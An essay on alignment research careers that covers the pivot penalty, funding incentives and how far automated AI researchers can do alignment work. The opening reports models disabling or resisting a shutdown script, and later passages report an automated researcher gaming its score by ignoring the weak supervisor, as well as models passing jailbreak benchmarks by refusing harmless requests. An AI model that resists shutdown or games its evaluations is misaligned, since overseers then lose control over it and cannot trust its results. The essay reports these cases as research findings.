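Reading what a model wrote while reasoning was often the easiest alternative. The DeepMind team did this to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The model had a series of mathematics problems to solve and had learned that it would shut down before finishing them. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the instructions to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they did not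 need to examine its activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

Reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming a weaker alternative to examining its activations. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. If companies can learn less from this reasoning, they will have a greater need for people who can examine activations. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argues that interpretability is useful even when it is unreliable, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. For example, researchers might find intentions in a model's activations that its written reasoning conceals.

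That would help interpretability researchers in general more than SAE specialists. If a company knows what it wants to detect and can collect examples, a linear probe will probably still be cheaper and better. SAEs would be more useful if the company suspected something was wrong with a model but did not know what to look for.

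## What it costs to change subfield

An alignment researcher whose method has disappointed, as SAEs did, has to weigh what they would lose by staying against the pivot penalty, the loss of impact that comes with moving away from earlier work. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured this penalty across science, mainly by citations. It found the penalty in every broad area of research, and the penalty persisted regardless of researchers' experience, collaborators or funding.

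### How to measure a move

Hill and colleagues infer what a researcher draws on from the journals she cites. They work out what share of the references in a new paper goes to each journal, and do the same for everything she published in the previous three years. If p is the list of earlier shares and q is the list of new ones, then:

pivot size = 1 − (p · q) / (‖p‖ × ‖q‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals one when the lists have the same mix of journals, which gives a pivot size of zero. When they have no journal in common, the pivot size is one.

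Suppose 60 per cent of a researcher's earlier references were to journal A and 40 per cent were to journal B. In her new paper, half the references are to B and half are to C, a journal she hadn't cited before.

1. Multiply the two shares for each journal and add the results: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.2.
2. Find the length of each list: √(0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.72 and √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71.
3. Divide 0.2 by the product of the lengths, which gives about 0.39. The pivot size is 1 − 0.39, or about 0.61.

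Three scientists' 2020 papers on COVID-19 illustrate the range of pivot sizes. For a scientist who had studied a coronavirus in camels, the pivot size was 0.18. For one who had worked on vaccines for HIV and influenza, it was 0.51. For one who had mostly modelled crime in cities and now modelled the spread of the disease, it was 0.95.

The measure applies to one paper at a time, and a second paper on the new topic counts as a much smaller move. If the researcher in the example writes another paper with the same mix of references, and her record is now half old references and half new, the pivot size falls from 0.61 to about 0.17. The penalty therefore describes a researcher's first papers in a new area better than the rest of her career there.

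### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues calculated pivot sizes for 25.8 million papers published from 1970 to 2015, averaging across each paper's authors. They sorted the papers into 20 equal groups by pivot size. They mainly measured impact by whether a paper was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year.

| Measure | Smallest moves | Largest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers among the top 5 per cent most cited | 7.4% | 2.2% |
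| The same share, compared with the researcher's own usual rate | 2.1 points higher | 1.8 points lower |
| Citations, compared with the average for the field and year | About 30% above | About 55% below |
| Average rank by citations | 58th percentile | 36th percentile |

The second row matters most to someone deciding whether to move. Comparing each person's papers with one another removes any fixed difference in ability or support between researchers who make large moves and those who don't. The gap then shrinks from 5.2 percentage points to 3.9, so about three quarters of it remains.

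Larger moves went with lower impact in 93.5 per cent of the 153 fields with enough papers to check, and in most fields the relationship has become steeper over time. The same pattern holds for American patents. Patents further from an inventor's earlier work were also worth less to the companies that owned them, judging by how share prices reacted on the day of issue. Scientific papers that involved large moves were less likely to be cited in later patents, which is a measure of practical use.

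Published papers probably understate how hard it is to change subfield, because some attempts are never published. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018. Almost all of those with the smallest pivot sizes became published articles within five years, but only about two thirds of those with the largest did. If 2.2 per cent of the published papers with the largest pivots became highly cited, the rate among all preprints with pivots that large would be about 1.5 per cent. The researchers describe this as a fall of two thirds, but their formula gives a fall of one third.

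### Moves that researchers did not plan

People often change topic when their work is going badly, so a weak paper after a move might reflect that trouble rather than the move. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed researchers to move whether or not their own work was going well. They used the retractions of 13,455 papers.

They identified 164,988 researchers who had cited one of these papers before its retraction but had not written it, and compared them with 162,793 researchers with similar publication records who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After a retraction, those who had cited the paper moved further from their earlier work than the comparison group did, by 0.025 on the pivot scale. Their chance of writing a highly cited paper fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper more than once, the move was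 0.037 and the fall was 0.7 percentage points.

These averages are small because most of the researchers barely changed direction. If the retraction reduced their impact only by making them move, then moving another 0.1 along the scale lowers the chance of a highly cited paper by 1.6 to 1.9 points. That is at least three times the drop that Hill and colleagues found by comparing each person's papers from 2010. A researcher may lose more impact from a move forced by someone else's mistake than from one she chose and prepared for. But retractions can also reduce impact in other ways, such as by making readers suspicious of a whole line of work.

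A smaller study of psychology gives some support to the second possibility. In 2015 a large project tried to repeat the findings of 100 psychology papers and failed for 64 of them. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed papers moved 0.014 further on the scale than a comparison group, and their chance of a highly cited paper fell by 1.5 percentage points. If the move alone had caused this, going from one end of the scale to the other would lower the chance by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but the failed replications probably also damaged the researchers' work directly. Both studies support the view that unplanned moves reduce impact, though they are weaker evidence of how much.

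COVID-19 drew scientists to a new problem. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on it from 2020. These had not had time to collect many citations, so the researchers judged each by how often its journal had published highly cited papers. Work on COVID-19 appeared in better journals than other work that took scientists equally far from their earlier research. But many scientists had to move a long way to study it, which offset most of the advantage. Those who already studied coronaviruses could benefit from the sudden demand without moving far.

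The penalty was also less consistent for COVID-19 papers. Larger moves went with lower impact in about 60 per cent of fields for these papers, compared with about 90 per cent for other papers from 2020. Part of this difference may be chance, because some fields had few papers on the disease. It could also mean that outsiders sometimes contribute as much as specialists when a problem is new and urgent enough.

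### What did not remove the penalty

A researcher might hope to avoid the penalty by moving at the right age or with the right help. Hill and colleagues checked four possibilities:

- Career stage: among researchers who had published equally often, moving another 0.1 lowered the chance of a highly cited paper by about 0.5 points in the first three years of a career and 0.3 points after ten years. A broader analysis instead found a slightly steeper penalty for older researchers. Neither found an age at which moving was free.
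- Team size: COVID-19 papers had on average 1.5 more co-authors than was normal in their fields. Large teams did better than small ones, but both paid the penalty.
- New co-authors: teams that included new collaborators also did better, and they also had less impact the further they moved.
- Funding: papers that acknowledged a grant mostly involved small moves. The penalty appeared with or without a grant.

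The penalty for moving remained substantial when the researchers accounted for all these factors and the authors' past impact together. Collaborators may still help someone who moves, since bigger teams and new co-authors were associated with higher impact overall. Working with an insider also reduces the team's pivot size. If Anna wrote a paper that was a 0.8 move for her and a 0.2 move for a colleague who already worked in the area, its pivot size would be the average, 0.5.

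### Why moving reduces impact

One possible explanation is that people lose their reputations when they move. Researchers in the new area may not read or trust papers by someone they don't know. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers that the same person had published in the same journal, where the name and much of the audience stay the same. The penalty was 26 per cent smaller than in a comparison of all the person's papers in the sample, so losing an audience may explain some of the penalty but probably not most of it. The test is imperfect because a general journal has many audiences, and its physicist readers may not know an immunologist's name.

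Even applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little reputation to lose, were less likely to be admitted if they wanted to change discipline, according to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026). A letter of recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage. This finding is only suggestive, because applicants who can get such a letter may already know more about the discipline. Those who enrolled in a new discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work, which suggests that admissions committees were reacting to a real difficulty as well as to an unfamiliar background.

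Another possible explanation is that newcomers lack knowledge that everyone in the field takes for granted, but this seems to explain little of the penalty. Highly cited papers typically combine mostly familiar ideas with a few unusual ones. Hill and colleagues estimated this mix from the pairs of journals that each paper cites. They found that papers far from their authors' earlier work had plenty of unusual pairs but too few familiar ones, yet the penalty was almost as large among papers with similar mixes.

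A list of journals is a crude record of what someone knows, though. It can't show whether an author is aware that a standard dataset contains errors or of which published results insiders distrust. Nobody could tell from Anna's references that she tries new methods on a random network. A lack of such knowledge could still explain much of the penalty.

The remaining possible explanation is that less talented or already failing researchers are more likely to move. Comparing each person's papers with one another rules out fixed differences in talent, and the retraction study makes it less likely that failing researchers choosing to move explains the whole penalty. Selection may even make the penalty look smaller than it is, because Hill and colleagues included only people with at least five papers or patents. Anyone who changed subject early, failed and left research would be missing from their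 data.

### What scientists want in return for moving

Researchers are reluctant to change direction. The economist Kyle Myers studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited proposals on narrow topics such as brain tumours in children. Each competition offered roughly $2 million to $3 million. Some scientists would have had to change their work a great deal to enter, and others hardly at all, so Myers could use their decisions to estimate how much funding it took to make up for a change of direction.

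Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million in research funds before changing direction by 30 per cent. No common NIH grant offers that much. An earlier draft, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a fairly small change would cost an extra $1 million a year.

*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that similarity to a scientist's existing work affected the decision to apply far more than money did. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

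Myers also compared grant winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but went unfunded because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a single grant did not change scientists' long-term direction.

These estimates measure what scientists demand to change subfield, which may include a preference for familiar work as well as any real loss. Even a high price may be worth paying. Myers (2020) concluded in *The Elasticity of Science* that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them.

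The dollar figures do not apply to alignment. A biomedical laboratory has equipment, staff and materials chosen for particular experiments, while many alignment researchers need only computing power and access to a model. But they too spend months learning before they can produce anything, and funders seldom pay for that time. Myers knew of no grant meant solely to let scientists change their laboratory's focus.

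### Outsiders who succeed

Some newcomers do very well, such as outsiders who enter a research field after an eminent scientist's early death. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared biomedical subfields that had lost one of 452 such scientists with similar subfields whose leading scientists had survived. In the 2015 version of the study, publications by people who had never worked with the dead scientist rose by 8.6 per cent. Most of these people came from other fields rather than from rival groups within the same one.

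The newcomers' success depends partly on timing. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, and most of those who came after a death entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished one. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the scientists had used their control of money or journals to keep others out while they were alive. But after a death, fewer outsiders entered subfields where the scientist's close collaborators had such control, or where researchers had settled on a narrow set of techniques.

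The newcomers also drew on a different body of research from the one the subfield normally used, often to answer its mainstream questions. This may explain how outsiders can succeed despite the pivot penalty. Pivot size measures how far a researcher's sources have changed. Someone who applies familiar knowledge to an unfamiliar problem may therefore hardly pivot by this measure, while someone who gives up her old knowledge and starts again pivots much further.

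In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, interpretability researchers made the easier kind of move between subfields by applying a method they already knew to a problem in evaluations. If they had tried to write more realistic tests instead, they would have been competing with evaluation specialists without the method that was their main advantage.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure. Biomedical research has many small, fairly separate subfields, each with its own leaders. A few companies employ many alignment researchers and control access to the leading models, so the departure of one famous person might open much less room for outsiders.

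### When staying costs more

The deep learning revolution is the closest parallel to a sudden change in alignment, and researchers who stayed in their subfield during it lost impact. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won decisively on a standard image recognition test, and machine learning turned from statistical methods towards deep networks. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 researchers who had published at the leading machine learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet.

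Researchers who kept closest to their earlier topics published more papers, but from 2013 those papers had less impact. Most researchers made a moderate change of direction. Average impact kept rising with larger changes, but the researchers who made them published less. Previously successful researchers and those in established teams were slower to adapt.

The two studies cover different conditions, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the pivot penalty. Hill and colleagues averaged over decades in which most researchers' old subjects were still worth pursuing. After 2012, the most influential machine learning conferences increasingly favoured deep learning, so expertise in older methods lost value while researchers were still using it. Almost everyone was new to deep learning, which probably made it easier to catch up. Bao and colleagues report that the popularity of the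 new topics doesn't explain their result, but the people who chose to move may have differed from those who stayed. The study also covers only one revolution, and the researchers in it could not have known that deep learning would succeed.

Scientists sometimes accept lower impact to keep their funding. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) examines American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China before relations between the two countries worsened. Those who moved further from their old topics tended to have less citation impact but lost less funding. A researcher about to lose her funding may therefore be better off changing topic, even if her new work is cited less.

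### How large the penalty is likely to be in alignment

Nobody seems to have measured the pivot penalty between alignment subfields, and this method would work badly there. Machine learning researchers publish largely at conferences, and the database lists each year's proceedings as a new journal. If Anna cited only the 2023 proceedings of two conferences in one paper and only their 2024 proceedings in the next, she would appear to have made the largest possible move even if her topic hadn't changed. Merging the years would fix this, but she could then change subfield without appearing to move, because the same conferences publish work on interpretability, evaluations and learning from human preferences.

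Hill and colleagues suspect that this problem affects their own results. Three small areas of computing, including distributed computing and computer hardware, are among the few fields where larger moves were associated with higher impact. The larger areas of computer science follow the usual pattern, in which larger moves are associated with lower impact.

Their figures for changes of field give a rough sense of scale. When a researcher moved into another of 22 broad fields, the average pivot size rose from about 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance of a highly cited paper fell by about 40 per cent. A move from interpretability to evaluations should usually have a smaller effect, because it stays within computer science and uses most of the same engineering. Moving from interpretability to agent foundations is closer to a change of field, since it means learning different mathematics and joining a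 different community.

Citations are an especially poor measure of how such a move would affect safety. If Anna joined the ten or so people in agent foundations, there would be few researchers to cite her, however good her work was. Hill and colleagues compare papers only with others in the same field and year, but their fields are far too broad to correct for the difference in size between two alignment subfields.

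Moving to a distant subfield can be worthwhile even if it makes a highly cited paper much less likely. If a researcher's usual chance of a highly cited paper is 5 per cent, the comparison within one person's work implies a chance of about 7.1 per cent for the smallest moves and 3.2 per cent for the largest. Suppose these chances also held for results that are useful for safety. The largest move would then be worthwhile if a useful result in the new subfield did more than about 2.2 times as much good as one in the old. In the summer of 2025, an SAE designer who thought better reconstruction would no longer make models safer could reasonably have expected a difference that large. A specialist whose subfield has only gone out of fashion has much less reason to expect it.

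## Which expertise lasts when AI systems do research

In the past, researchers who changed subfields had to learn most of what they needed themselves, which may explain part of the pivot penalty. AI systems can now read a literature, write code and run experiments for them. This makes moving easier, but newcomers can also get from these systems some of what Anna spent four years learning.

How much of Anna's expertise this affects depends on which steps of a research project AI systems can do. Suppose she wants to know whether a lie detector will work on a company's next model. She has to choose this question over others, design a test that a bad detector would fail, implement the test, interpret the result, and judge whether it should change what anyone does. In 2026 two teams each gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 very different kinds of research problems. It did well when it had a score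 showing which ideas worked, but badly when it had to judge the ideas without one.

### Problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI systems to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing). Five copies of Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these automated researchers repeated a cycle:

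1. It read a shared survey of the literature and a ranking of the methods tried so far.
2. It chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it, before seeing any results.
3. Another AI system checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The automated researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and returned the result.

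Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. If the untrained model got 0.6 and the trained one 0.9, the method closed 75 per cent of the gap. The team combined these shares with a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another would score 30 per cent overall, and a method that made no progress on one of the two would score zero.

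Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The team disqualified methods that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but did not check other abilities.

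For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods, covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. The team then implemented each proposal and scored it the same way. The best automated method beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

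Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both raised the safety score and passed the checks on the model's other abilities. A researcher who had seen such a result might have fixed the problem quickly. The automated score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. On deception, the human ideas closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, while the best automated method in one run closed 82 per cent. However, that method was only 20 per cent better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time, resources and incentive.

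*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which the humans could iterate. The task, a problem in scalable oversight, was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the copies' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

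### Problems without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data differs from the data a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, and computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

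The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. Before the experiment, 12 of the study's co-authors had given a median forecast of a 30 per cent chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 co-authors who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents did all the necessary engineering without human help, apart from a bug in the software that ran them.

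Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their reading of the results. They tried to reduce these problems by publishing the reviews and repeating one project with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way. They have not yet reported results for stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.

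Chen's team and Kirgis's team both used Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why Chen's results were so much better. The agents received different help, but the most obvious explanation is that they worked on different kinds of problem. Chen's automated researchers could try 150 methods and keep the one with the highest score. Kirgis's agents had no such score and had to recognise for themselves when an approach was failing.

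### What a specialist adds at each step

Neither study tested whether AI systems can choose a good question, because people had chosen all the questions. The agents did choose their own approaches, and their early ideas were often reasonable. The original authors told Kirgis's team that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. In Chen's study, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that started without one, although all 60 could draw on the human-written literature. Wen's team found that giving each automated researcher a different starting direction helped a lot, even when the direction was vague, because otherwise they all settled on similar ideas.

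A specialist therefore adds little by suggesting a standard approach to a familiar problem, but may add much more by noticing a problem that nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues point out that automated researchers have no score to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model scored perfectly on the existing tests, and the important question was whether to believe that score.

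A well-designed test becomes more valuable when AI systems can optimise for it quickly. Chen's team once scored its automated researchers on a single prompt injection benchmark. Their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 per cent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Models could also score well on some jailbreak benchmarks by refusing harmless requests. Someone who knows the subfield can anticipate such tricks and add a test that exposes them. If Anna had told automated researchers in 2024 to reduce SAE reconstruction error, they would probably have succeeded and repeated the subfield's mistake much faster. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to replace proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

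Specialists have lost the most in implementation. Kirgis's agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Chen's automated researchers each cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five automated researchers working for 6.4 hours cost $128, while one human idea could cost up to $1,200. These figures leave out the GPUs and the work of building the benchmarks, but the difference is large enough that Anna can't expect her skill at running standard experiments to remain scarce.

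The agents were less reliable at interpreting results. In the project on tables of data, the agent tried a few ways of using the model's internal activity to detect a change. When these failed, it concluded that no such method could work, which the human reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". High scores can also mislead. One of Wen's automated researchers found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. The score rose, but the result was not evidence about supervision, so the team disqualified it. Anna's habit of testing methods on a random network guards against the same kind of mistake.

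Kirgis's agents also had trouble judging whether their results mattered. AI reviewers found many of the same faults in their drafts as the human experts did, but mixed them with a lot of minor complaints. It is unclear how good these reviewers were, since they might have been just as harsh about an excellent paper. The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the human reviewers, said that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Neither agent started again, although both had more than half of their credit left at the end. An experienced researcher would be more likely to see which objection was fatal and abandon the approach while there was still time to try another.

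### What employers expect

MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has twice interviewed people in the field about the skills they need. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues spoke to 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. They divided researchers into three types:

- Connectors link theory to experiments and create new research agendas. Paul Christiano is one of their examples.
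- Iterators run experiments quickly, usually on existing agendas, and learn from the results. Neel Nanda is one of their examples.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

In 2024, safety teams at the leading AI companies most wanted Iterators, because those teams had a large backlog of experiments. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. Few wanted more Connectors, partly because most small organisations had formed around one Connector's ideas and needed people to carry them out.

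For its update, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more everyday experimental work. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years, and more people with research taste who could direct AI systems. Senior researchers who could supervise others were already scarce.

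Both studies record opinions, and MATS describes the second as a synthesis of impressions. The people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs. When a reader asked how well the first study's forecasts had held up, MATS replied that it had not expressly assessed this. The definitions of the types have also changed slightly. In 2024 a Connector was someone who linked theory and experiment, but in the update it is someone who creates an entirely new paradigm, which is much rarer. The interviews are better evidence of what employers wanted at the time than of what they will want in 2028.

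Even if the forecast is right, it does not clearly favour specialists or generalists. yams and colleagues say most Connectors are fixed on a single agenda but have to absorb many different theories before they can contribute much. Iterators can move between projects more easily, but they can also spend years in one subfield. A specialist whose main strength is running experiments seems more exposed to automation than one who can see what is wrong with the subfield's agenda.

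### Cheaper entry and harder checking

If AI systems do most of the work, people outside a subfield can enter it more easily. But someone still has to check the work, and this may take knowledge that newcomers lack. Both effects can be real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project takes a specialist 100 hours to carry out and 20 to check, and a newcomer 200 and 100. AI systems then cut the time to carry it out to 10 hours for either of them.

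| | Specialist | Newcomer | Newcomer's time relative to specialist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 120 hours | 300 hours | 2.5 times |
| With AI, when people must check the work | 30 hours | 110 hours | 3.7 times |
| With AI, when a reliable score does the checking | 10 hours | 10 hours | Equal |

In the second row, the newcomer saves 190 hours, so entering the subfield takes much less work than before. But the specialist can now finish nearly four projects in the time the newcomer needs for one. In the third row, the specialist has no advantage left. Whether automation helps or hurts specialists therefore depends largely on how hard their results are to check, and on how much better they are at checking than at everything else.

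The MATS interviews are some evidence that experience helps with checking. Senior engineers could tell when AI-written code was poorly designed, while junior ones often accepted it and built programs that someone later had to rewrite. A newcomer in the example might likewise check the work for five hours instead of 100 and never learn that it was wrong.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks with no clear standard of success, and that AI systems could make systematic mistakes on them that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Researchers would then be confident that a model was safe when it was not. If that is right, specialists are valuable only when their deep knowledge lets them notice such mistakes. A specialist who learned from the same literature as the AI system might miss the same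 ones.

Work on known failures such as sycophancy looks most exposed to automation, since it already has many benchmarks. Interpretability is partly exposed. Scoring a linear probe against labelled examples is straightforward, but deciding whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is correct takes more judgement. In agent foundations, software can check a formal proof, but not whether the definitions capture what matters about a real agent.

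Some of what Anna knows is also hard for an AI system to find. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that people in the field's shared offices learn a lot that nobody publishes, partly because they can't always state their honest views in public. Her reputation may last too. Employers told MATS that working with someone or hearing about them from a trusted colleague gave them better evidence than publications did. If AI systems make papers easier to produce, employers will have even more reason to rely on these sources.

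Her advantage in judgement may not last for a whole career, though. Kirgis's agents did noticeably better when they reasoned for longer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that AI systems could make up for poor research taste by trying very many ideas. For now, that works best where experiments need few resources and a good score exists. The paper also suggests that better ways of supervising strong models could help to train automated researchers for vaguer tasks, such as deciding a project's scope. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only over days of work, because each attempted fix could take a long time to test.

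### How to acquire taste without junior work

Junior researchers have usually acquired research taste by doing the kind of work that AI systems are taking over. According to yams and colleagues, Iterators develop it by running many experiments and following the wider discussion in the field, while Connectors need long arguments with experienced people. If organisations stop hiring juniors to run experiments, fewer people will be able to develop taste that way. Connectors depend on senior researchers, who are already short of time. Kidd called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety.

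AI systems could also help people learn taste faster. A student who once ran one experiment a week might now run ten, and would see more ideas fail in a year than Anna saw in four. But the student has to do the thinking. According to yams and colleagues, experienced Iterators make strong predictions about how an experiment will turn out. A beginner could practise this by writing down a prediction before the AI system starts and, if it was wrong, finding out why. A beginner who only reads the system's summary may finish many projects without learning to tell a good result from a bad one.

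Flawed AI research could be useful for teaching. Kirgis and colleagues published the agent's paper on personas together with the expert's review. A student could look for the fatal problem in the paper, decide what the agent should have done instead, and compare her answers with the review. This would be much quicker than spending months on a bad project, though a student who has never had to abandon her own idea may not learn how hard that is.

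None of these studies tracked whether junior researchers who delegate more to AI systems develop worse judgement. Until one does, a beginner has good reason to do at least a few projects largely by hand in one subfield, with a mentor who will say which results to distrust. Employers told MATS that three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or only under close supervision, so a beginner will probably need longer than that.

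## Choosing how narrow to go and when to leave

A beginner who spends a year or more in one subfield is betting that it will still matter once she knows it well. Whether the bet is worth making depends mainly on how much more she would produce as a specialist, how likely the subfield is to be superseded, and how much of her skill would still be useful if it were. A small model shows how these three factors trade off. Its values are invented because nobody seems to have measured them for an alignment subfield.

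### A break-even model

Suppose a generalist produces 1 unit of useful research a year. A specialist produces 1.6 units a year (d) while her subfield is live, but only 0.7 (s) after supersession, which has the same probability, h, every year. The chance that the subfield is still live in year t is (1 − h)^t, so her expected output that year is:

s + (d − s)(1 − h)^t

If h is 20 per cent, the specialist can expect to produce 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.42 units in the first year and about 0.99 in the fifth. Her expected total over five years is 5.9 units, compared with 5 for the generalist. The table gives the value of h at which their five-year totals would be equal.

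| Specialist's situation | Break-even yearly chance of supersession |
|---|---|
| Already trained, s = 0.7 | 35% |
| Already trained, skills transfer better (s = 0.9) | 58% |
| Spends the first year learning and produces nothing, s = 0.7 | 13% |

A trained specialist can do better than a generalist even in a subfield with a 35 per cent chance of disappearing each year, although half of all subfields with that risk would be gone in about 20 months. Someone who still has to learn the subfield needs a much safer one. At a yearly risk of 13 per cent, half would survive for almost five years. It can therefore make sense for a specialist to stay in a subfield that isn't worth entering for a newcomer.

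In the model, a specialist who loses her subfield stays at 0.7 for good, but in practice she could retrain. If a trained specialist spent one year at 0.7 after her subfield was superseded and then worked as a generalist, she would break even at 67 per cent instead of 35. Someone who would find it hard to leave should therefore be more careful about specialising. The model also omits the generalist's option to wait and see which subfields last before specialising.

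Averages also hide rare large successes. A 2 per cent chance each year of a result worth 50 units adds one unit a year on average, as much as everything the generalist produces. If depth makes such results more likely, the model understates the value of depth. But depth may not make them more likely, since the inventors in Conti's study had breakthroughs somewhat more slowly when they kept to one technology.

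Finally, the model treats each specialist's risk separately, although everyone in a subfield is affected at once when it is superseded. A specialist then has to compete for work with her colleagues, many of whom have the same skills, so her value to other employers may be lowest when she needs a new job. Generalists share some risks too, such as the automation of routine experiments.

### What advisers recommend

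The plainest advice to specialise comes from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023), but it is for people entering research on AI governance, the rules and institutions for AI. Ngo tells them to "pick one relevant topic and try to become an expert on it". He lists about two dozen topics that lack an expert, such as how to detect hidden data centres, and thinks a newcomer could advance knowledge of one within six months. He expects newcomers to branch out gradually, and thinks that people who start with broad strategy do worse because they have no detailed knowledge to build on.

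His advice on alignment research is different. He tells beginners to find the best mentor they can, even outside alignment, and to choose work that gives quick feedback. He thinks people from physics and mathematics overestimate how long they need to study before they can do research on neural networks. He also expects most research directions to fail. In the model's terms, he thinks the learning period is short and the risk of failure is high, so relying on depth is risky even though researchers can acquire it quickly.

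In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), Charlie Rogers-Smith recommends that newcomers learn enough to discuss the main areas of deep learning sensibly, and that they learn one of them well. For that one, he suggests reading at least ten or so of the main papers, stopping when further reading adds little, and then doing research or repeating published experiments. This takes much less time than Anna's four years, but it is enough to join a research group, where he thinks people learn most easily.

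Neel Nanda wants beginners to start research even sooner. He advises them to spend at most a month on the basics of interpretability, learning a little about many things. They should then spend two to four weeks on tiny projects of one to five days each, and after that work in sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, they should review it and switch projects unless the current one is going very well. He thinks choosing good questions is one of the slowest skills to learn, so he tells beginners not to worry about it at first.

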